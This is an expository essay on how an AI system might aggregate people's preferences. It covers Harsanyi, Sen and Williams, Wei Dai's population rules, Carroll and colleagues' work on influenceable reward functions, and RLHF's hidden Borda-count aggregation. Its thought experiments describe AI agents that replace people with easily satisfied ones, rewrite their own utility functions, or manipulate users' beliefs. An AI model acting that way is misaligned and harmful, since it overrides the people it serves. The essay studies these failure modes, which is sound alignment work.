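Harsanyi excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but in Harsanyi's words, "not with his whole personality". Stuart Russell follows him in *Human Compatible*. He writes a person's utility as her own well-being plus other people's well-being multiplied by a factor, which is negative if she wishes them harm. He suggests that designers of AI systems give the negative part no weight.

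Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences, and Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. Frustrating someone else can't be enough, because that happens whenever two people apply for one job. A rule excluding preferences that object to other people's preferences would also exclude Harsanyi's own disapproval of envy. Sen and Williams conclude that his exclusion rests on a simple moral view that no formal test can capture. Some cases are also borderline, such as a victim's wish to see her attacker punished, which might express either malice or a sense of justice.

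They add that it's hard to keep a consistent scale after removing part of someone's preferences. Suppose Ann cares nine times as much about Ben's failure as about her own garden, and that the two parts of her utility add up. Under the range rule, her garden counts for 0.1 if we normalise before removing the malice, but for 1 if we remove the malice first. Normalising first punishes her by neglecting an innocent wish, so removing the malice first seems closer to Harsanyi's view that she still belongs to the community.

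### Preferences about other people's lives

Preferences for other people's well-being can also distort the sum. Suppose a doctor can treat either Ben or Cat. Ben would gain 1 and Cat would gain 2. Ben has ten friends who would each gain 0.2 from his recovery, and Cat has no friends. Treating Ben adds 3 to the total and treating Cat adds 2, so Cat goes untreated because she has no friends, even though she would gain more than Ben.

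The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore such concern for others, whether kind or malicious, if it doesn't affect the welfare of the person who has it. If Ben's illness would make his friends suffer, Ng would count their suffering but not their mere preference that he recover.

Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction between personal preferences, about what someone has or does herself, and external preferences, about what others have or do. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and from those of their admirers. Dworkin called this a form of double counting and thought it denied people the right to equal treatment. The admirers are different people and each is counted only once, but pointing this out doesn't answer Cat's complaint.

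Excluding external preferences conflicts with the Pareto principle. Sen's example involves two people and one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other person enjoy it. The other person would most like the prude to have to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about their own reading, she reads it and he doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. A sum that counts only personal preferences can therefore rank an outcome above one that everyone prefers. Harsanyi's theorem still applies to the preferences that remain, but no longer to people's full preferences.

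Excluding external preferences would also remove most of what a utility function over world histories was meant to include, such as wishes about strangers, forests, justice and the distant past. A less drastic option is to give them less weight. Sen and Williams discuss a general form of this idea, in which something matters only if somebody wants it, but its importance doesn't depend only on how much they want it. They point out the awkward consequence that something could remain highly valuable while the desire for it faded almost to nothing, then become worthless when the desire disappeared entirely.

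### Preferences about the total

Some people want total welfare to be high, utilitarians among them. If we include this wish in the total, we have to know the total in order to calculate it. Let $s$ be the sum of everyone's other utilities, and suppose that Ben also gains $k$ for each unit of total welfare. Then

$$W = s + kW, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{s}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the total is twice $s$, and the ranking of histories stays the same. If $k$ is 1, the equation has no solution unless $s$ happens to be 0. If $k$ is 2, the solution is $W = -s$, so a history that is better for everyone in every other way has a lower total. When there are many such people, their values of $k$ add up, so ten people with a mild concern of 0.1 each are enough to produce the case where $k$ is 1.

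Other wishes can produce a contradiction. Suppose Ann has a utility of 1, and Ben has a utility of 1 if their total utility is below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. If Ben's utility is 1, the total is 2, so his utility must be 0. But if his utility is 0, the total is 1, so it must be 1.

Histories in Oesterheld's model contain only states of the world, so we can't score a history by its total welfare until we have defined the total. We can avoid this circularity by first adding up the preferences that don't mention the total, and then letting Ben's wish refer to that sum. His wish no longer causes a contradiction, but it counts everyone else's welfare a second time, so it is an external preference with the widest possible scope.

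### Idealising preferences first

Some preferences seem to deserve no weight because they rest on mistakes. In Heathwood's example, a diner wants the cherry pie only because she doesn't know it will make her ill. To exclude such preferences, Harsanyi distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which we see in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He includes only true preferences in his sum. He thinks this respects her autonomy because we correct her present wishes only by appealing to what she wants more deeply.

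The case for giving priority to better-informed preferences is strong when someone is mistaken about how to get what she wants. The diner doesn't want to be ill, so an agent that gave her the pie would frustrate a preference she already has. Ng thinks it uncontroversial that better-informed preferences should take priority when ignorance is the main problem, and mentions the wide support for fluoridating drinking water.

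Adaptive preferences, which people form to fit their circumstances, are harder to correct. Sen and Williams describe people under a severely oppressive regime who lack the courage to want freedom, or who have never had the experience that would lead them to want it. Jon Elster named the pattern after the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. More information may not help, since someone can know all about freedom and still have learned not to want it. We could ask what she would want if she had grown up elsewhere, but the answer would depend on which upbringing we chose.

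Critics object that idealisation replaces people's wishes with somebody's view of what they ought to wish. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) criticises Harsanyi for excluding decisions made rashly or in strong excitement. He argues that this makes the theory inconsistent with the account of choice it starts from, and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

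Sen and Williams observe that utilitarianism appeals to us because it seems sensible to bring about what people want. But a true preference, meaning what someone would rationally want, may be one that nobody actually has. If people never come to have their true preferences, the correct policy could leave them dissatisfied for ever. Institutions would also be needed to study these preferences, and those institutions would change them.

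Critics' most serious charge is that idealising preferences has no obvious stopping point. Harsanyi says that moral preferences, by definition, give equal weight to everyone's interests. Most utilitarians also think that other moral views rest on confusion. If we exclude preferences that come from confused thinking, we might have to exclude all those that come from non-utilitarian moral views. Someone's preference that promises be kept for their own sake would then not count, and the total would match utilitarianism because the preferences that conflict with it had been excluded.

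Harsanyi could stop well short of this by correcting only factual errors and faulty reasoning about how to get what one wants. Those corrections require a theory of rational choice but not a second theory of what is good. They would handle the cherry pie case but would not remove the wishes of a well-informed sadist. Harsanyi treats excluding those wishes as a further step, since he accepts that malice may be among a person's true preferences. He also admits that he has no general theory of which interests are legitimate, and says that a satisfactory one would be a major advance for utilitarian moral philosophy.

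## Whose preferences count when the agent can change or create them

Choosing weights assumes we know whose preferences we are weighing. A powerful AI agent could undermine that assumption by creating people, killing them, or altering what they want. In 2007 a member of an online forum for utilitarians asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe, if the aim is to make the two match. Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, argued that the obvious ways to prevent this create other problems.

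### Three lists of people

Dai's post imagines an AI that adds up people's utilities for a whole history, and considers three rules about whose utilities to include. We can name them as follows:

- The everyone rule includes all the people who exist at any time in the history.
- The alive-now rule includes the people who are alive when the agent makes its decision.
- The fixed-date rule includes the people who were alive at one particular date.

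In symbols,

$$W_{\text{all}}(h) = \sum_{n \in N(h)} u_n(h), \qquad W_{\text{now}}(h) = \sum_{n \in N_t} u_n(h), \qquad W_{\text{fixed}}(h) = \sum_{n \in N_{T_0}} u_n(h),$$

where $N(h)$ is everyone who ever exists in $h$, $N_t$ is everyone alive at the time $t$ of the current decision, and $N_{T_0}$ is everyone alive at the fixed date $T_0$.

Suppose ten people would each have a utility of 0.7 if the agent left them alone. The agent could instead kill them, which gives each of them 0, and create ten new people who are fully satisfied with the world as it is.

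| Rule | Keep the ten | Replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Alive now | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed date (today) | 7 | 0 |

Under the everyone rule, the agent kills the ten. If there were room for both groups, it would keep everybody, for a total of 17, so it kills the ten for the food, space or energy they use. It could also let them live and persuade them to be content with what they have. This also scores 10 if the sum uses the preferences they end up with.

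The alive-now rule removes this motive, but it makes the agent disagree with its later self. Suppose ten more people will be born over the next thirty years, and the agent must then choose between two policies.

| Policy | Original ten | Ten newcomers | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 14 |

Today only the original ten are alive, so the agent wants its later self to choose A. In thirty years all twenty will be alive, and an agent that still follows the alive-now rule will choose B. By today's count that is a loss of 3. The agent can prevent this loss by rewriting itself now to follow the fixed-date rule, so that it counts only today's people at every later decision.

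The agent would have no reason to change back. Hibbard proves that an agent whose utility function stays the same over time will not choose to modify itself, provided that it has unlimited computing power, nothing in the environment can tamper with it, and it changes only for a strict improvement. Another program could score higher on that function only by choosing a better action in some later situation, but the agent's own program already picks the best action in every situation. The fixed-date rule scores histories the same way at every decision, so its utility function stays the same. The alive-now rule doesn't, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

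In the comments on the post, Mitchell Porter objected that only a badly programmed agent would rewrite itself like this. He argued that the agent's real utility function varies with time, so it has no reason to adopt a different function frozen at today's value. Whether he is right depends on how the agent judges its later decisions. If it judges them by the people alive now, it has a reason to freeze the list. If it judges them by the people who will be alive then, it has no reason to freeze the list, but it does have a reason to choose who will be on it, since ten easily pleased people alive in thirty years would score 10. Armstrong's correction term, described earlier, could cancel both motives, but it would leave the agent willing to sacrifice anything its later self will care about.

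The alive-now rule also needs a definition of "alive". A commenter imagined an agent that freezes a dying woman to save her life. While she is frozen, she has no current preferences, so from then on the agent may disregard her.

### Rule by one generation

The fixed-date rule is at least consistent, but Wei Dai doubts that any utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on the people alive at one arbitrary time. Suppose ten founders would each gain 0.1 if people still spoke their language in a thousand years, and a million people living then would each lose 0.5 by having to speak it. Only the founders' preferences count under the rule, so preserving the language raises the total by 1. Their preferences still count after they die because their utility functions cover the whole history.

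Some commenters found this acceptable because many people alive today care about future generations, and the sum already includes that concern. That concern might protect the million speakers quite well. But their interests would then count only because the founders happened to be kind, much as Cat's treatment in the previous section depended on how many friends she had. The founders would also probably care most about descendants who resembled them.

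Hibbard's periodic updates would count later generations' preferences, but his agent would still have a motive to keep those generations small or use up resources before they arrived.

### Everyone who could exist

If every cutoff date is arbitrary, perhaps the list of those whose preferences count should include the dead, the unborn, and people who could exist but never will. Wei Dai attributes this approach to the economist Robin Hanson and asks whether the AI should then add up every logically possible utility function with equal weight.

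That sum would give no guidance at all. For every utility function $u$ with values between 0 and 1, there is an opposite function $1 - u$. Each pair adds 1 to the total in every history:

$$u(h) + \big(1 - u(h)\big) = 1.$$

Adding up the pairs gives every history the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer a flourishing world to a ruined one.

Unequal weights would break the tie, but somebody has to choose them. Giving more weight to simpler functions doesn't help much, because a function and its opposite are about equally simple. This was also true when the task was to infer Ann's preferences.

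Hanson replied in the comments that a tie leaves the sum unable to decide but doesn't make it wrong. He would break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would prefer to exist, and then satisfying them. Existing creatures would then decide ties, which brings back the problem of one generation's power. He calls his view "dealism" and thinks of moral weights as the terms of a deal. Creatures get weight because they have something to offer, or because others who have something to offer care about them. Future people have nothing to offer the builders of an AI, so they would count only through the people who care about them. One commenter thought this sounded more like realpolitik than utilitarianism.

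Hanson argues against restricting whose preferences count. Someone who starts by ignoring possible creatures, he warns, may go on to ignore future ones, then animals, then people with low IQs, until only the values of the project team and their friends are left. This is a fair warning to anyone who restricts the list for convenience, but the unrestricted sum is still unusable.

### What a new satisfied preference is worth

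The everyone rule leads to replacement because it treats creating a satisfied preference as just as good as satisfying an existing one. Population ethics, the field that compares outcomes containing different people, offers several alternatives. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit says that the hardest questions arise when two outcomes contain different numbers of people. Replacement is such a case, because ten people ever exist in one history and twenty in the other. One of his questions is whether it would be better in itself if more people existed, provided their lives were worth living.

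The total view counts the welfare of a person the agent creates exactly like anyone else's. A prior-existence view counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever the agent does. A critical-level view counts everyone, but adding a person improves the outcome only if her utility is above some level $c$.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a more radical answer, which he calls antifrustrationism. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal. On this view, creating a preference that will go unsatisfied does harm, but, he writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*).

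We can compare these views by measuring each person's utility on a scale from 0, where all their preferences are frustrated, to 1, where all are satisfied. Suppose that creating a person with utility $u$ adds $u - c$ to the total. If $c$ is 0, creating anyone with any satisfaction is an improvement, which is a simple version of the total view. If $c$ is 1, creating a fully satisfied person adds nothing and creating anyone else makes things worse, as antifrustrationism requires. Critical-level views put $c$ between 0 and 1.

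The table shows the same ten people with a third option, in which the agent adds ten newcomers with a utility of 0.3 each and the utility of each of the original ten falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

| View | Keep the ten | Replace them | Add ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, $c = 0$ | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Critical level, $c = 0.5$ | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Antifrustrationism, $c = 1$ | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| Prior existence | 7 | 0 | 6 |

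The table subtracts $c$ only for newcomers, since subtracting it for the original ten too wouldn't change the ranking in any row.

A newcomer's own preferences don't determine what $c$ should be, just as they don't determine Hammond's zero level. Even the total view requires a further judgement about which lives are worth living, and the threshold might well be 0.3 instead of 0. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for someone if satisfying her desires is good for her. If frustrating a desire merely fails to benefit her, the worst possible life is worth 0, and creating someone can never make things worse. If frustration is bad in itself, the zero level must be higher up the scale.

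A critical level $c$ raises the number of fully satisfied newcomers needed to outweigh the original people, but as long as $c$ is below 1, enough newcomers still can. With $c$ at 0.5, each one adds 0.5, so fifteen of them outweigh the original ten by 7.5 to 7. An agent that needed few resources to create contented people could easily create fifteen.

Antifrustrationism removes the motive, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent births instead. A child whose utility would be 0.95 out of 1 lowers the total by 0.05, so her existence makes things worse unless other people want her to exist strongly enough to make up for it. This is hard to accept, since most people would think that a long and happy life with a few disappointments is better than no life. It is even harder to accept if preferences cover whole world histories, because hardly anyone will live in the history she would rank highest,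 and so nearly every new person would count as a loss.

The prior-existence view avoids the problem of the zero level because it adds up the utilities of the same people in all the histories it compares. But it ignores the people an agent might create, even if their lives would be terrible. If creating a thousand miserable servants would raise one existing person's utility by 0.01, and no existing person objected, then on this view the agent should create them. An agent that updated its list of whose preferences count would start to count the servants as soon as they existed, and would then want to undo what it had done.

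### Preferences for existing

niplav asks what happens if the newcomers' strongest preference is for their own existence. Suppose a strong wish to have been born is partly genetic, and parents can select embryos for it. On a view that counts possible people, we should then enlarge the population as quickly as we can, with most of the new people modified to have this wish.

Beings created for their strong wish to exist needn't enjoy their lives. niplav expects that selecting very strongly for this wish would do little for happiness, even if the two usually go together. The agent also isn't restricted to creating humans, and the being that most wants to exist might be an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

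Every history that contains the holder of this preference satisfies it, so it can't affect any choice between histories in which she exists. It can affect only the choice of whether to create her, and its effect there depends on the zero level. If a satisfied preference has positive value, the agent can produce any amount of value by making beings that want nothing else. If it has no value, as Fehige holds, the agent has no reason to make even one such being.

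Counting only existing preferences may not prevent this sort of outcome. niplav describes a preference P that as many physical copies of P as possible exist. A preference can refer to itself in this way, much as a computer program can print its own code. If anyone now holds P, the agent might fill the universe with systems that hold it.

How far this goes depends on the list of people whose preferences count. Suppose one of ten people holds P, and each copy counts as a person. Under the alive-now rule, each copy joins the list when the agent makes it, so after 90 copies, 91 of the 100 people on the list hold P. Under the fixed-date rule, only one of the ten people on the list holds P. To satisfy P, the agent could still use everything that nobody else wants, including perhaps most of the galaxies. The other nine would be safe only if they cared about what happens there, or if the scale limited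 how much each further copy could add to P's satisfaction.

### Satisfying people by changing them

Changing someone's preferences is replacement on a smaller scale, since the person stays alive but preferences that are easier to satisfy replace the old ones. Zinke argues that this is sometimes right. Her first case is a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Lessons won't help, so her parents do better to encourage an interest in painting, sport or perhaps punk. Her second case is the honeymoon couple from the first section, who can't both be satisfied unless at least one of them changes their preferences.

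If an agent may change people's preferences in order to satisfy them, it is hard to say where it should stop. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, she intensely wants it to be even. If everyone used the machine, total preference satisfaction would be as high as it could be for the existing population, although nothing outside their heads would have changed.

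Under antifrustrationism, an agent gains nothing by creating new desires and satisfying them. But deleting a frustrated preference is no worse than satisfying it, unless the sum also includes preferences that people used to have.

People might object that they don't want anyone to interfere with their wishes. Zinke answers that this objection is itself a preference, so the machine could change it first. Once the daughter no longer minds losing her ambition, removing it violates nothing she wants. This answer works if the sum uses the preferences people have after the change. It fails under the fixed-date rule, because the daughter's original wish for no interference counts throughout the history, so the interference still violates that wish even if the machine changes it first.

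Zinke suggests satisfying people's actual preferences where possible and changing them only where it isn't. This rule fits her examples well, but she can't find a reason for it within preference utilitarianism, which values satisfied preferences and gives no weight to autonomy or to whether people form their own wishes. The reason would have to come from another moral theory.

A commenter on Wei Dai's post was less worried about an AI that persuades us to enjoy life as we find it, because people have long given such advice and there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade us. Dai replied that an AI that ran into those limits would alter us physically instead. He added that an AI not clever enough to persuade us might build a more powerful AI to help, and the second AI could simply make the first one satisfied with the way things are. Both would then shut down, leaving humanity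 as it was.

Holding people's preferences fixed causes a different problem. niplav argues that any stable preference implies a preference for keeping it, because a person who stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. An agent that serves existing preferences would therefore have to prevent them from changing, although we normally want people to be able to reflect on their values and improve them. niplav doesn't expect this to matter much in practice, because human brains probably contain no fully consistent preferences to preserve.

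### One person, several judges

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same problem for a single user whose preferences change. They represent everything that affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, by a cognitive state $\theta$. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The total reward over $H$ steps is

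$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The formula is incomplete until we say which $\theta$ judges each step.

In their main example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first theory scores −100, because Bob judges it by his original preferences. Each later one scores 100, because he now judges as a believer. The total is therefore −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur and plans at least three steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

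Judging every step by the person's original preferences prevents this, but it can fail in the opposite way. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his original preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although each step scores −10 by his new standards. Carroll and colleagues show that the gap can be arbitrarily large. They also point out that an AI that met Bob when he was already a believer would work to keep him one.

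They compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Who judges the AI's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Her old preferences become locked in, or lead her somewhere she hates |
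| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves her development unchanged | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less useful |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider right | The designers need a moral judgement to pick it |
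| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

The last of these is their own proposal ("UD" stands for "unambiguous desirability"). A policy qualifies if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing, so no version has reason to wish that the AI had never existed. The AI must choose a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This seems a sensible standard for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, where all the versions may agree that some change is good. In Bob's case the versions disagree, so the AI must do nothing.

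Several of these objectives correspond to the rules for populations. Real-time reward resembles the everyone rule, because it counts whichever selves come to exist, and the AI can replace a critical self with an easily pleased one. Initial reward resembles the fixed-date rule. Retraining the system from time to time on the person's latest preferences is like the alive-now rule. Its weakness is that once the AI has made Bob believe in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them each time it consults him. The natural-shifts objective suggests another rule for populations, which is to count whoever would have existed if the agent had done nothing. That would stop the agent from choosing whose preferences count, but it would ignore anyone who existed because of the agent, however badly their lives went.

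Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Carroll and colleagues consider simple worlds in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one after it changes. They prove that an AI that maximizes total real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if her average reward afterward can exceed the best she could get without it. A short horizon removes that incentive but creates others. For example, clickbait raises a user's interest now but destroys her trust later, so a recommender system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

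Carroll and colleagues also observe that we can't identify bad influence from the numbers alone, because the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that seems desirable. For instance, Bob could be a boy who hates piano practice at first and comes to love it. Most people would judge the two cases differently, but an AI that saw only the rewards couldn't tell them apart. Zinke ran into the same difficulty when searching for a principle, since what matters is how a preference arose, which can't be inferred from the amount of satisfaction.

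We might instead treat a person's successive selves like separate people and weight each one. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew among those who have studied welfare for changing selves, and note that the question is still open. If only the selves who come to exist have weight, the AI can increase the influenced Bob's share by bringing him about early and keeping him around. Giving both possible Bobs the same fixed weight prevents this. But each conspiracy theory then scores −100 with one Bob and 100 with the other, for a total of 0. If both Bobs also give doing nothing a 0, the AI has no reason to prefer either course unless we give one Bob more weight, which amounts to deciding which Bob to believe.

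Utility functions over whole histories can directly evaluate a change in a person's preferences. These reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation of their model. A history includes what happens in Bob's brain, so he can rank histories by how he comes to change his mind. He might welcome a friend arguing him out of an opinion but object to an AI producing the same change by controlling what he reads. An agent that served his present preferences would then allow the kinds of growth he approves of. This looks like the best way to avoid both manipulation and lock-in, though few people have worked out such preferences in any detail. It would also protect the preferences of a Bob who is already a believer and wants never to hear a good argument against his views.

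## What preference training and learned utilities add up in current AI systems

Developers already train language models on the preferences of many people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's choices between responses into a single score and trains the model to raise it. The score roughly resembles the global welfare function, but it doesn't generally rank responses by people's total utility.

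### From people's choices to a score

The developers first show people, called annotators, a prompt and two responses, and ask which response is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most developers use, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

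Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 1 higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces response $y$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$.

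Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and the starting model produces each half the time. The fitted scores differ by about 0.4. If $\lambda$ is 1, the trained model produces A 60 per cent of the time, but if $\lambda$ is 10, it does so 98 per cent of the time. An agent that maximised total utility would also choose the best response every time, so favouring one response this strongly is compatible with utilitarianism. But it makes mistakes in the scores more harmful.

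RLHF differs from a sum over histories because annotators compare a model's responses rather than the histories that follow from them. An annotator may choose the clearer of two explanations of a mortgage, but her choice doesn't reflect whether a reader who followed the advice later lost his house. RLHF also adds up comparisons rather than people, so someone who labels 1,000 pairs has ten times as much influence as someone who labels 100, and people who are affected by the model but label nothing have none.

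The standard approach also treats disagreement as error. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach takes conflicting choices to be noisy observations of one shared standard. This is the mistake described earlier of treating two people's preferences like two guesses about Ann. It does little harm when annotators are checking whether a summary is accurate, but more when they disagree about what a good answer is.

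### Counting wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what the score measures when annotators disagree. "Hidden context" is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals the average probability that a response beats another one.

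In Halpern and colleagues' proof, each response's predicted average win rate at the best fit must equal its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the response with more wins must have the higher score.

Counting wins ignores how strongly people prefer one reply to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose a reply about the grant has a utility of 0.5 for 80 per cent of students and 1 for the rest, while another reply has a utility of 0.6 for the 80 per cent and 0 for the rest. The reply about the grant has the higher average utility, 0.6 to 0.48, but it loses 80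 per cent of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot give it less often.

This isn't simply majority rule. Suppose five people compare three responses and always pick the one they prefer.

| Response | Utility for three people | Utility for two people | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 20% |

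A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But B gets the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to C. If the developers had left C out, A would have won. The three people who like A could also make it win by pretending to prefer C to B. The Borda count therefore rewards lying, as do several of the normalisation rules discussed earlier.

Developers may change the winner without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' separate choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The scores then rank responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and A comes first.

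Near-duplicate responses, which language models often produce, also matter. If the model had written A in four slightly different wordings, and people were indifferent between the wordings, each version of A would win 54 per cent of its comparisons and B only 52 per cent. Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. This requires a measure of how similar two responses are, but most work on alignment and social choice treats responses as an unstructured list, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes.

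RLHF implicitly aggregates people's preferences by Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this count is an average over people in which each person's utility for a response is replaced by its percentile among all the responses. In the table, the three people contribute 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, however large the gaps between their utilities. This is another way of putting people on a common scale, and it depends on which responses are available.

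Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support adding percentiles, because they don't represent preferences over lotteries. Suppose Ann gives four responses utilities of 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and Ben gives them 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 1. A coin toss between the first and last responses has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, so both would prefer it to the second response, which has a utility of 0.3. But the second response has the highest Borda count, because both rank it above the third, so an AI system that maximised the learned score would choose it.

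The learned scores rank responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are random in the same way for every response, as they might be if annotators were just tired or careless. The scores don't rank responses this way in the Pell Grant case, where low-income students depart from the average in a particular direction for a particular reply.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. If the low-income students preferred the reply about the grant by only 0.1, the comparisons would be the same, but the other reply would have the higher average. The researchers also point out that giving less weight to strong preferences can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

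### Overruling everyone

So far the reward model could give each response any score. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it calculates scores from their features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show that such a model can score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen with Bradley–Terry and a wide range of similar fitting methods. The result applies to models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights, and assumes that each annotator ranks all the responses by a formula of the same kind.

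The following small example isn't theirs, but it shows how this can happen.

| Response | Detail | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 |

Three quarters of the annotators like detail and the rest dislike it. Everyone likes courtesy, but cares about it half as much as detail. The majority ranks the responses A, B, D, C, and the minority ranks them D, C, B, A, so everyone prefers D to C. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model weights detail at about 0.92 and courtesy at about −0.44, so it ranks C above D.

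The negative weight on courtesy comes from the other comparisons. A beats B three quarters of the time, which requires a clear gap between their scores. They differ only slightly in detail, so detail needs a large weight. That weight alone would make A and B beat C and D too often, so it is offset by a negative weight on courtesy, which A and B have and C and D almost entirely lack. The unanimous choice of D over C barely affects the fit because the two responses are so similar.

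The gap between C and D is tiny, but the weights also apply to new responses. Between two equally detailed replies, this model would score the ruder one higher, which nobody wants. It also fails a condition that Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever such a ranking exists and the features allow it. Here the majority's ranking is A, B, D, C, and positive weights on both features would produce it.

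Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It favours responses that win many majority contests but never reverses a unanimous preference. Later work has tried to make such guarantees more practical. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often but doesn't guarantee them. Developers often train the features as well as the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly describe their systems. But according to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy have found failures of unanimity in richer reward models too.

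### How much utility is lost

A method can rank some responses wrongly and still do fairly well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They consider one prompt at a time and give each user utilities between 0 and 1, which assumes a common scale. Each user picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where a larger $\beta$ makes choices less random.

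Randomness in people's choices gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers one response will pick the other almost half the time, while someone with a strong preference rarely will. But the curve $\sigma$ flattens out, so doubling the strength of a preference less than doubles its effect on the choice.

Gölz and colleagues use this to show that some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6, so that people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time. About 19 per cent of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the remaining users give the special response 0 and all the others 0.1. Averaged over users, every comparison is then an even split, so no method can identify the special response. That response has an average utility of 0.19,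 compared with 0.08 for any other, a ratio of 2.3.

In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.34 when $\beta$ is 4.6. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is higher than this, but at most its square, or about 5.5.

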